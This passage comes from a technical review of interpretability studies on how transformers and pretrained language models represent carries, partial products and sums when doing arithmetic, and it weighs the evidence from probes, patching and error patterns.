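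| What the patch moves into a problem with sum 62 and carry 10 | Donor with sum 62, carry 5 | Donor with sum 65, carry 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 2 | 2 |
| The incoming carry | 7 | 7 |
| The column total | 7 | 0 |
| The answer digit itself | 7 | 0 |

A donor with a column sum of 72 wouldn't help, because 72 + 5 also ends in 7. The ring is some evidence that the slot holds the carry itself at the middle depths, since the states after block 3 were in order of the carry and hadn't yet grouped by answer digit. But without the second kind of donor, the swaps show only that the slot holds the carry or something that already includes it.

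The results for columns 4 to 6 were weaker, with only partial shifts. Patching column 4's own slot had no effect up to block 3 and succeeded in only 15% of cases after block 4, not much better than the 10% expected from random digits. Patching column 5's slot at blocks 2 and 3 succeeded in 36% to 39% of cases. The network writes column 5 before column 4, and it needs the carry into column 4 for both digits. Satariyan and colleagues therefore propose that it assembles this carry at column 5's slot and then passes it on. Unlike a two-layer network, theirs has enough layers to do so, but they haven't identified the attention heads involved. Alternatively, several positions may hold parts of the information, so that no single patch can replace it.

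Most of the remaining errors were in columns 3 and 4 and were off by 1. A carry that is 1 too high or too low would produce this error. So would a slight misreading of the answer digit, because the networks arrange the digits around a circle, where the nearest wrong digits are one step away.

### Does learning to multiply teach partial products?

These networks learned only multiplication, whereas Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply two-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. They trained on 80% of the 8,100 possible problems. They also wrote questions about the partial products of four methods. For 47 × 36, these include 7 × 36 for standard multiplication, 40 × 30 for the lattice method, 4 × 47 for Egyptian doubling, and a sum of thirty-six 47s for repeated addition.

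They asked the questions before and after fine-tuning the models on multiplication. Then they reversed the experiment by fine-tuning them on the partial products and testing them on the full problems. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Gemma: partial products after learning to multiply | Gemma: multiplication after learning partial products | Llama: partial products after learning to multiply | Llama: multiplication after learning partial products |
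|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +4.1 | −6.1 | +40.6 | −3.7 |
| Lattice | +6.8 | −10.7 | +40.8 | −0.2 |
| Egyptian | +3.6 | −9.6 | +29.6 | −2.7 |
| Repeated addition | −29.0 | −20.3 | −59.0 | −0.9 |

(The average gains quoted in their text, 17.45, 18.35 and 10.45 points for the first three methods, are lower than the averages of these figures.)

Deng and colleagues conclude that the models don't use partial products to multiply. They argue that a model would probably use one method at a time, so they find it suspicious that three improved together. They add that if partial products were steps in the model's calculation, practising them should have improved its multiplication. In their view, the models learn associations between groups of symbols, and 7 × 36 becomes easier because its symbols form part of 47 × 36.

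The three methods overlap too much for the first argument to work. A model that used only the lattice method would practise 7 × 30 and 7 × 6, which add up to 7 × 36, a partial product in the standard method. Egyptian doubling uses 4 × 47, which is also a product of a one-digit and a two-digit number. All three sets consist of easier multiplication problems, so we would expect some improvement whether the model had learned one method, several or none. Repeated addition is the only set without products, and the only one on which accuracy fell. A model could also use different methods for different digits.

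The second argument assumes that fine-tuning on partial products changes nothing else. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. A small transformer learned to write out long division and solved 260 of 300 problems with one-digit divisors. Its training then returned to addition and subtraction alone. After 20,000 more steps it solved none of the 300, although its subtraction had improved from 98.07% to 99.42%. The reasoning of Deng and colleagues would imply that subtraction played no part in the model's long division, even though each written step had included a subtraction.

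Deng and colleagues' models may have forgotten less than Kasliwal's, because Kasliwal's network was tiny and Deng and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. To measure how much they forgot, one could fine-tune the same models for equally long on unrelated problems and check whether their multiplication accuracy falls as much. Llama's accuracy declined little anyway, and if Deng and colleagues tested it on the 810 problems they had set aside, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

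Better partial products may also fail to help because the model can't add them up. Kasliwal describes a network that multiplied 983 by 43 by writing out the partial products. It got all six right, from 900 × 40 = 36,000 down to 3 × 3 = 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. More training on partial products would not have helped this network, because it needed training on adding six numbers in one step.

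Other results suggest that partial products help when a model learns them together with the final sum. Deng and colleagues found that training models to write out the steps raised accuracy from 73% to between 86% and 98%, depending on the method. Bai and colleagues began training with written rows and running sums, and the resulting network still multiplied perfectly after the rows were removed. The transfer test gives reason to doubt that teaching the pieces separately is enough to improve the whole calculation, but it doesn't rule out that a model computes partial products without writing them out.

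### Why the first and last digits come early

Deng and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 that gives more weight to how accuracy varies across the digits of the answer. When multiplying longer numbers, their models learned the first and last digits quickly but struggled with the middle ones, so the plot of accuracy by position is U-shaped.

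They explain it by asking how well a few operand digits determine one digit of the answer. A choice of some operand digits and an answer digit is a "subgroup", and its quality measures how nearly the chosen digits settle the answer digit. The quality is 1 when they settle it completely. For each position, Deng and colleagues take the best subgroup that a given number of operand digits allows:

Q_k(C_j) = the highest quality of any subgroup that predicts answer digit C_j from k operand digits.

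Here k is the number of operand digits, not columns. For two-digit numbers and k = 2, the quality is 1 for the last answer digit, fairly high for the first, and low for those in between. With a larger k, the quality rises at every position, but the middle digits are the last to reach the quality of the others.

On this account, a model first learns the rules that use few digits, and moves to rules that use more digits only after it has learned all the simpler ones. A researcher could test this by revealing the operand digits gradually during training. If the account is right, accuracy on the middle digits of the answer should improve only once the operand digits they depend on are visible.

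Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar learning order in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, where they trained a one-layer transformer to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. The model learned the ones digit and the highest digit faster than the rest. They point out that the ones digit needs no carry and that the highest digit is only a carry.

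In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. These transformers also learned the answer's digits from both ends inwards, even when they had to write the answer in a different order. When adding four numbers, they learned the highest digit first and worked down to the ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data. In the addition task, only the highest digit of the answer correlates with a single operand digit, and the others become predictable only with some information about carries. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of the sum with a random digit during training, the network failed to learn the lower digits, even though addition on paper starts with them.

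The early success on the highest digit counts against the idea that networks learn column multiplication from right to left, as a pupil would. The highest digit comes last in that procedure, so a network that gets that digit right before mastering the middle columns must be estimating it in some other way.

But we can't tell from the U whether a network will go on to learn the middle digits, or how it will compute them if it does. Bai and colleagues' ordinary network learned the first two digits it wrote and the highest digit almost immediately, then the hundreds digit, and never mastered columns 3 to 6. Their network with the extra loss also started at the two ends but reached 99% accuracy. Satariyan and colleagues' spaced networks learned from the outside in as well, and they contain something very like a carry, since swapping states in them moved the answer by the amount expected from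 a carry.

Subgroup quality has the same limitation. Once a subgroup contains all the operand digits that matter, its quality is 1 for any answer digit, whether the network adds up digit products and carries or uses an enormous lookup table. Deng and colleagues contrast shortcuts with algorithms, but their measure describes only which digits a rule takes into account, not how the network combines them.

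### How far the results disagree

The three main studies reach different conclusions partly because they tested different models in different ways:

| | Bai and colleagues | Satariyan and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two layers, trained from scratch | Six layers, trained from scratch | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, already pretrained |
| Training | Four-digit products with working gradually removed, or answers plus a loss on t_k | Four-digit products, answers only, spaces between digits | Fine-tuning on two-digit products, answers only |
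| Main evidence | Linear probes, attention patterns, effect of the extra loss | Arrangement of hidden states, matched patching | Accuracy on related questions, order in which digits improve |
| Quantity | Column totals and digit products | Carry, or column total | Partial products of four methods |
| Direct test of causal use | None | Strong for columns 1, 2, 3 and 7, partial for columns 4 to 6 | None |

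Only Satariyan and colleagues changed an intermediate quantity and got the answer the procedure predicts. Their finding applies to small networks whose training strongly favoured forming a carry. They see no conflict with evidence that pretrained models rely on rules of thumb, since training on ordinary text never required those models to handle carries systematically. There is especially little need to do so for two-digit products, because a large model could memorise much of the 8,100-entry table.

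All three also use one-line problems, and a 2026 argument holds that this choice creates much of the difficulty.

### Is multiplication difficult, or only in one line?

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies, since a middle digit of the answer depends on operand digits throughout the prompt. In reply, Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in one line and having a network process them in a single pass, not from multiplication itself. When long multiplication is done on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits.

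To support this, Wei arranges two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row i and column j contains a_i × b_j. All values then move diagonally, one cell per step, towards the leftmost column, where row k collects the products for column k of the answer. At each step, every cell in that column divides its value by 2, keeps the remainder and passes the quotient on as a carry. Each cell's update therefore depends only on the cell itself and its immediate neighbours.

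A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, the network multiplied every test pair correctly at all lengths up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,200 decimal digits per operand. Small transformers learned the single step perfectly on the same grid but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it.

This is good evidence that a suitable layout can make multiplication easy, but it is less clear that the result corrects the diagnosis for a transformer that must answer in one pass. The grid supplies every digit product in advance and lines up the columns, and Wei trained the network on the correct result of each intermediate step. Bai and colleagues' ordinary network had to learn all of this from answers alone. Information also still has to cross the grid one cell at a time, so the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, and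 a two-layer transformer can't take thousands of steps in one pass. Wei defines long-range dependency as a joint property of task, layout and network, so the diagnosis remains true of the combination that Bai and colleagues studied. Wei also tested only binary numbers.

The spaces in Satariyan and colleagues' experiment were a small change in layout, but they raised a network's score from 1% to 89%, which fits the broader point. The numbers were still on one line, so a network can overcome much of the difficulty without a grid.

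Like the multiplication program of Das and colleagues, Wei's rule can work by columns without forming t_k. Take 7 × 7, which is 111 × 111 in binary. The third column from the right has three products of 1 and an incoming carry of 1, for a total of 4. On the grid, the products arrive one at a time, and the column's cell starts passing on carries before all the products have arrived. The cell holds 1, 2, 2, and finally 0, which is the correct digit. The network gets 49 even though this cell never holds the total of 4.

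## Do pretrained language models represent carries when they add?

Probes can decode carries from several pretrained language models, with accuracies from about 71% to nearly 100%. These models learned to add as a by-product of predicting text, without being trained specifically on carries. However, a linear probe could score 100% from the operand digits alone, because a carry depends only on whether a weighted sum of the digits reaches a threshold. The case that the models represent carries therefore rests instead on the layers at which quantities become decodable, the mistakes the models make, and the effect of changing the supposed carry.

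Three studies probed for carries directly. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) followed them through the layers of one model. *The Shape of Addition* looked at sums of three long numbers, and Dalton compared two training stages of another model. Two other studies looked for related quantities. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* searched for the first digit of the answer, and Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, searched for running totals.

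| Study | Model | Sums | Where the probes read | Carry accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Two three-digit numbers | Last token of the prompt, each of 32 layers | Nearly 100% by layer 19 | 50% |
| *The Shape of Addition* | Qwen3-4B | Three ten-digit numbers | Just before the fifth answer digit, last of 36 layers | 96.8% | 33% |
| Dalton | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Two numbers of two, four or six digits | Last token of the prompt, average of 32 layers | 71% to 74% | 55% to 57% |
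| *Probing for Arithmetic Errors* | Gemma 2 2B IT | Two three-digit numbers, total below 1,000 | Equals sign, each of 26 layers | Not probed | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Mainly Qwen-72B | Up to 14 short numbers | Plus and equals signs, each layer | Not probed | – |

Dalton's lower scores don't show that Olmo represents carries less clearly. Dalton's prompt asked for step-by-step working, so at the prompt's last token the model was about to start an explanation and didn't yet need a carry. Yan's prompt, "Calculate: a+b = ", required the answer straight away. Dalton also trained each probe on at most 192 problems.

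### Is the order of decodability the order of computation?

Llama-3 writes a number of up to three digits as a single token, so it must produce all of 804 in one step when it answers 478 + 326. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports that probes could decode all three answer digits from Llama-3-8B at that step. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit at a time, and in these models the probe for the ones digit stayed below 24% accuracy while the model was producing the hundreds digit.

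Yan trained a separate logistic probe at every layer. The layout of the expression became decodable first, and by layer 14 a layout probe trained on two-digit sums was almost perfect on four-digit sums. Carries out of the ones, tens and hundreds columns became steadily easier to decode from about layer 14 and were almost perfectly decodable by layer 19, as were whole sums at about the same depth. The separate digits of the answer came later, with probe accuracy levelling off only after about layer 28.

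For the last stage, Yan used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. The correct answer first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31. Yan interprets the sequence as support for the view that the model computes in stages rather than matching memorised patterns.

The order could also reflect how precisely the operands must be represented for each probe to succeed. Yan's layout probe classified sums by whether the larger number comes first (45 + 23), the smaller comes first (23 + 45), or the two are equal (66 + 66). Rough estimates of both numbers are usually enough for this. Detecting a carry into the hundreds requires more precision, since it depends on whether a sum such as 78 + 26 reaches 100.

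The probe for whole sums had to pick one of ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, which requires the value of a + b to the nearest unit. All three targets depend only on where a weighted sum of the operands falls. Probes could therefore start to read them as attention brings more exact information about the operands to the last token, even if the model has not yet added anything.

The digits of the answer are harder to recover. If the state holds the operands separately, a linear probe can't recover the ones digit across all sums, because the digit returns to 0 after 9. Between 500 and 509 the digit never wraps around, but identifying the total there is the same as identifying its ones digit. Yan's probes could therefore read the ones digit at layer 19 when the sums were limited to a range of ten, but needed about layer 28 when they weren't. The probe for unrestricted sums also had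 only 800 training examples, compared with 3,200 for each range of ten. The layer at which a probe succeeds depends on the probe's task as well as on the model.

Qwen3-4B does not show the same sequence. In *The Shape of Addition*, layer-by-layer probes for the column's own sum, the correct digit and the digit the model would write all stayed close to chance until layer 24, then improved together. Information about the incoming carry rose and fell before layer 24, then peaked with the others. Separate probes of the attention and MLP outputs showed that carry accuracy jumped most sharply in the attention outputs. This is consistent with information arriving from the operands, but attention could also be bringing in a carry computed at another token.

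Probing for the operand digits at the same token and layers would help interpret the carry curve. If the digits of 478 and 326 also became readable between layers 14 and 19, the curve would give no evidence beyond the presence of those digits. Yan's experiments include no such control and no intervention, and Yan says they do not show that the model uses the decoded features. One could test the proposed order by swapping the carry at layer 19 and checking whether the digits at layer 28 change accordingly.

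### Running totals in long sums

Before these studies of carries, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model keeps a running total. In 13 + 24 + 41, the second plus sign is the first place where a model could have computed 13 + 24 = 37. They trained MLP probes on the hidden states at these plus signs to pick the running total from ten possible values.

In the later layers of Qwen-72B, the best accuracy fell along the expression, from 100% at the second plus sign through 99%, 74% and 62% to 37% at the equals sign after the last number. In the first ten layers, it fell only from 92% to 75%. With a prompt to ignore the sum and answer "apple", accuracy dropped in the later layers but not in the first ten. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early layers compute the total regardless of the task and that the later layers compute it again when the task requires it.

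A running total is a weighted sum of the digits, so an MLP probe could compute it from the separate numbers. The effect of the "apple" prompt still shows that what the later layers hold depends on the task. For three-digit totals, probe accuracy rose above chance first for the ones digit, then for the tens and hundreds at later layers. Chen and colleagues compare this with the order in which people add columns, but they did not probe for carries, and the order in which digits become readable is as ambiguous here as it is in LLaMA-3.

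In their one causal test, Chen and colleagues blocked attention so that tokens after the second plus sign could get information about the first two numbers only through that sign. Qwen-72B still answered many sums of one-digit numbers correctly, though markedly fewer than usual. The plus sign therefore holds enough information for later tokens to finish some of the sums. It may hold the sum of the first two numbers, as Chen and colleagues believe, but it could also hold the two numbers separately for later layers to add.

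### A correct digit behind a wrong answer

If a model represents a carry correctly but fails to use it, a probe might find the correct answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors* reports something like this for the hundreds digit. Gemma 2 2B IT rarely gets these sums wrong. In a separate count, it made 3,329 errors in 319,972 sums, and all but one involved the hundreds digit.

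The 800 problems used for probing contained far more errors than that, because the experimenters balanced right and wrong answers. In the last few layers, circular, logistic and MLP probes were about 92% accurate at predicting the digit the model was about to write. Probes trained to predict the correct digit instead also scored above 90%. About half the model's answers were wrong, so even if all of a probe's mistakes fell on those sums, it must have found the correct digit for at least 80% of them.

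The plain linear probe failed at every layer, as one would expect if the deeper layers arrange the digits around a circle. Its failure also bears on whether the other probes merely read the operands. Every total in this experiment was below 1,000, so the hundreds digit never passed from 9 back to 0, and a simple regression on the operands is enough to find it:

hundreds digit = (a + b)/100 − 0.495, rounded to the nearest whole number.

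For 471 + 327 = 798 this gives 7.485, which rounds to 7. If the deep layers held the values of both operands as weighted sums, the linear probe should have done well there. Its failure suggests that they don't, unless 560 training examples were too few. The earlier check also showed that probes could read the operand digits at layer 5 but not the answer. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the successful probes found something the model had already computed.

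They may not have found a correct answer, though. Suppose most of the model's errors are close calls such as 478 + 326 = 804, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the carry from the ones changes the hundreds digit from 7 to 8. Only about one in ten of the sums the model gets right would have tens digits that add up to 9. In a sample that is half errors, the model would be wrong on about ten close calls for every one it got right. A probe could learn to pick the model's second choice whenever the state lies between two digits. It would usually be right, even though the state never singled out the correct digit.

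The same possibility applies to the error detectors. The experimenters built five, including a pair of probes that predict the model's output digit and the correct digit and flag an answer when the two predictions differ, and a single MLP trained to recognise errors directly. Most exceeded 90% accuracy and some approached 95%. A rule that flagged every sum whose tens digits add to 9 would catch every error of this kind and wrongly flag about 10% of the correct answers, for an accuracy of 95%.

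*The Shape of Addition* interprets its error probe, which was 82.4% accurate, as detecting states close to the boundary between two digits. The counts for Gemma 2 2B show which answer digits were wrong but not what the columns added up to, so they can't show whether that model's detectors do the same. Testing a detector only on sums whose tens digits add up to 9 could settle this.

The detectors work as practical tools whichever explanation is right. After training on bare sums, they were about 85% accurate on addition steps inside word problems. But when the experimenters asked the model to redo the wrong steps that the best detector flagged, the model corrected at most 11.8% of them. This does not test causal use, because the experimenters changed the prompt rather than intervening on the hidden states.

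### What off-by-one errors reveal

Of the 705 errors Qwen3-4B made at the fifth answer digit in a test set, 657 (93%) were off by exactly one. *The Shape of Addition* interprets these as lost or invented carries, assuming that the model otherwise adds each column correctly.

To check this assumption, the experimenters trained an MLP probe to predict the column's own sum, from 0 to 27, on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe was 89.35% accurate, and they conclude that most errors come from the carry. But a column sum is as easy to compute from the digits as a carry is, so the probe's accuracy may show only that the three digits were available, and the model could still have added them wrongly.

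The location of the errors is better evidence. For each column, *The Shape of Addition* defines a "carry potential", which adds up everything to the right:

Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the one after)/100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1. The paper proposes that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number:

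P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ, σ is the size of the noise, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit for Qwen3-4B was σ ≈ 0.05. At that level of noise, a potential of 1.02 leads to an error about 34% of the time and a potential of 1.5 almost never.

The rate of off-by-one errors followed this pattern, with peaks near whole numbers and low stretches between them (R² = 0.80). The fitted noise increased as the model added more numbers, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. Mistakes in adding a column's own digits should not depend on the digits to its right, so the peaks support the idea that most errors come from how the model processes the digits to the right.

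Behavioural tests on much larger models show the same concentration. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits. They counted a mistake as a "close carry" error if the first wrong digit was one too low when the column to its right totalled 10, or one too high when that column totalled 9. These totals correspond to potentials just above and just below 1. Close carry errors made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers, an error unrelated to carries.

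The excess of errors at column totals of 9 and 10 suggests that the models misjudge whether there is a carry, rather than working out carries correctly and then losing some at random. Random loss would affect totals of 10 and 17 equally often, since both produce a carry. The models also seem to judge each case separately. On problems with 15 close carries, Bie and colleagues could often predict where the first error would fall by assuming that each one failed independently with the same probability.

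Baeumel and colleagues propose that models that write one digit at a time make these misjudgements because they look only one column ahead. When the tens digits add up to 9, that column alone doesn't determine whether a carry will reach the hundreds. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did indeed do poorly on these sums, whether or not the ones column produced a carry, and did well on the rest.

They calculate that this method would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to Gemma's 97.1% and somewhat above Mistral's 94.6%. But this assumes that all 19 possible sums of two digits are equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so the method should get about 95%. Gemma did better than that, and with one worked example in the prompt the two models reached 98.0% and 97.5%. Some information from the ones column therefore seems to reach the first digit. The poor probe scores for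 the ones digit don't contradict this, because a model can carry correctly by representing only that 8 + 6 is at least 10, without representing that it ends in 4.

*The Shape of Addition* reports that Qwen3-4B's final states vary smoothly with the carry potential, Φ, even among problems with the same carry. The states therefore seem to hold a graded quantity rather than a definite digit. This is a problem for the idea that the model adds by columns, because column addition carries whole numbers, not values like 1.51. A model whose confidence in a whole-number carry varied might produce a similar gradient, as might one that roughly estimated the whole sum without computing a separate carry.

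A probe recovered the correct carry from its estimate of Φ 92.1% of the time. The digits alone could account for this accuracy, since Φ is the same weighted sum of digits that determines the carry. The last layer adds a further ambiguity because the model has almost chosen its output by then, and the column's own sum and the answer digit together determine the carry.

### Changing the carry inside the model

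*The Shape of Addition* next tests whether moving a state along this graded quantity changes the answer. For problems in which the column's own sum ends in 3, the experimenters calculated the average last-layer state for a carry of 1, where the answer is 4, and for a carry of 2, where it is 5. They then shifted individual states by different amounts along the direction from the first average to the second.

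| State before the change | Carry potential | Push needed to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 4 | 1.62 | About 0.5 towards 5 |
| Wrong 4, should be 5 | 2.00 | About 0.3 towards 5 |
| Wrong 5, should be 4 | 1.96 | About 0.1 towards 4 |
| Correct 5 | 2.36 | About 0.5 towards 4 |

The errors flipped more easily than the correct answers, as expected if the errors lie near a boundary. But the two averages differ in the answer digit as well as in the carry, and only the final conversion into token probabilities comes after the last layer, so any direction from "about to write 4" to "about to write 5" would have this effect. A better test would add the same direction to a state with a column sum of 6 and a carry of 1, where the model is about to write 7. The answer should become 8 if the direction raises the carry, but not if it only favours 5 over 4.

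The paper also uses probes to correct answers from outside the model. One probe estimates the column's own sum and another estimates Φ. If no plausible carry reconciles these estimates with the model's digit, the method replaces that digit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%.

In a version that required exact agreement, replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised the score from 86.7% to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. The carry is evidently harder to recover from the model's state than the column sum. This fits the idea that carries cause most of the errors, but the corrections don't show that the model's later steps use either quantity.

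Dalton's interventions are a more demanding test, because they target the carry in problems where changing it should alter only one answer digit. In the first, Dalton pushed the hidden state along the direction a probe had found for the incoming carry. Across 73 problems, this favoured the predicted answer no more than equally large pushes in random directions did.

The second method learned which directions to swap between two problems. The selected swap replaced about half of the state's 4,096 dimensions at layer 7 but produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of 64 test pairs at the earlier training stage and 12.5% at the final one. A third method copied the whole state at eight consecutive tokens, just before the model worked out the relevant column, and did not produce the complete predicted answer in any of 64 pairs.

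These failures don't show that Olmo ignores carries. The information may be spread over more tokens and layers than the interventions reached, and after a patch the model can still attend to earlier tokens that hold the original carry. Dalton also notes that the methods may have targeted the wrong place, or that the model may not have a separate carry to swap.

Of these interventions, only the pushes to Qwen3-4B's last layer reliably changed the answer as predicted, and they acted on a single answer digit at the end of the model's computation. None of the interventions tested a carry that must pass through several columns. In 478 + 326, for example, the tens carry only because of the carry from the ones, so a model that adds by columns would need the first carry to work out the second.

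## Which other methods of adding could explain what the probes find?

Dalton's attempts to change a carry inside Olmo mostly failed, possibly because the model has no separate carry to change. Researchers have proposed several other ways that pretrained models might add. Most of these don't require an exact carry, but a probe could still decode one from the operands' digits.

### A rough size and a last digit

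For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku produces an estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5. Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within 5 of 92, so the model doesn't need to compute whether 6 + 9 reaches 10. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If it is further off, the answer still ends in the right digit but is wrong by 10 or more.

A companion paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes how the researchers traced these paths. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using units called features, most of which respond to a recognisable pattern. At the equals sign, one group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes sums ending in 5. Another group responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and promotes sums near 92. The researchers call these lookup-table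 features.

They also explain why the model needs such features. A feature adds up its inputs and responds if the total f is above zero. Suppose it receives the two operands separately and responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Since

f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4),

it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect sums of 5 in general. (A linear probe can't read the answer digit from separate operand digits for the same reason.) The model first has to recognise particular combinations of operands.

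When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed but the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 is consistent with adding 9 + 9 in the ones column, but by the same pattern, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91. The paper warns against reading much into the exact numbers.

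Neither result tests for a carry, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 both produce one, as 6 + 9 does. A more informative experiment would replace "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 1 plus ends in 2", which produces no carry. Combining an estimate of 92 with a last digit of 3 would then give 93. Column addition would give 83, provided that the replaced feature also supplies the carry.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where the model said it had carried the 1, and found the same features as for the bare sum. The model's explanation could still describe something they missed, because the largest imitation network for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

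### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They propose that these models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line and one circle together make a helix, so the whole arrangement is called a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the circle with T = 10, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The T = 100 circle already includes the ones digits' contribution, so no carry has to pass between the circles. For a sum above 100, such as 64 + 59 = 123, the T = 100 circle gives the position of 23, and the line has to supply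 the remaining 100.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests the helix in GPT-J by giving the model a problem with a different first operand, then patching in a helix fitted to the original operand. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the model's real hidden state and 3.09 for a polynomial fit of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. At the last token, a helix for a + b also reproduced much of the real state's effect. The paper proposes that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

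Kantamneni and Tegmark established how GPT-J represents the operands and the sum, but not how it computes the sum from the operands. They suspect that the MLPs use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they couldn't find these products in the model, so it could be using another method that starts and ends with the same representations. The helix for a + b also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses a modified method.

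Small networks can add numbers on a circle in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines transformers trained on modular addition, where totals start again from 0 at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. Some networks added angles, a method known as the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that gives 6. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and doubling that gives 18, which is also 6 o'clock. If the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction, so the network needs another circle for that pair.

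A probe would find circles in both kinds of network. To distinguish them, a researcher has to check whether the network becomes less certain as the operands move towards opposite sides of a circle, which should happen only in networks that use the Pizza method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model might use circles. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and tried adding along it. Fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. An R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number, which is too large for exact addition.

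When GPT-J gave a wrong number, its answer was too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 27.9%. Lost carries can't be the main cause of the answers that were 10 too low. A model can lose a carry only if the ones digits add up to at least 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that this was no more common among these errors, of which they had more than 400, than among the others. They blame the step that turns the helix into an answer. A poor estimate of the sum's rough size would also explain errors of 10 in both directions.

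### Separate circles for separate digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose a way of storing numbers that several methods of adding could use. They trained a circular probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000. The probes got every digit right for 91% of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was typically no higher than 20%, and a single circular probe for the whole number identified fewer than 1% of numbers.

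Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit of 375 to the opposite side of its circle, which should shift that digit by 5. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn the 7 into a 2 and make the answer 325. The model gave exactly the predicted answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. They acknowledge that the model may hold other copies of the number, or may have passed some information on before the layer they changed.

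A probe for the tens digit can't distinguish their tens-digit circle from Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with T = 100, although the two seem to differ. The position on the first circle should stay the same from 70 to 79 and jump at 80, while the position on the second moves a little with every number. But the probe can also get the tens digit from the second circle by rotating it back by 4.5 numbers, which puts 70 and 79 at 65.5 and 74.5. Dividing by 10 and rounding then gives 7 for both, and the same works for every other tens digit.

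The intervention can't distinguish them either. Half a turn of the second circle adds 50, which changes 75 to 25 because the circle starts again at 100. Adding 5 to the tens digit has the same effect. A twentieth of a turn would be a better test, because it would change 375 to 380 on the second circle but would end halfway between 7 and 8 on a circle for the tens digit.

Levy and Geva started from the model's mistakes. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model stores the total as a single slightly noisy value. It doesn't favour digit circles over the helix, because an error on one of the helix's circles could also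 leave the last digit intact.

### Many partial rules

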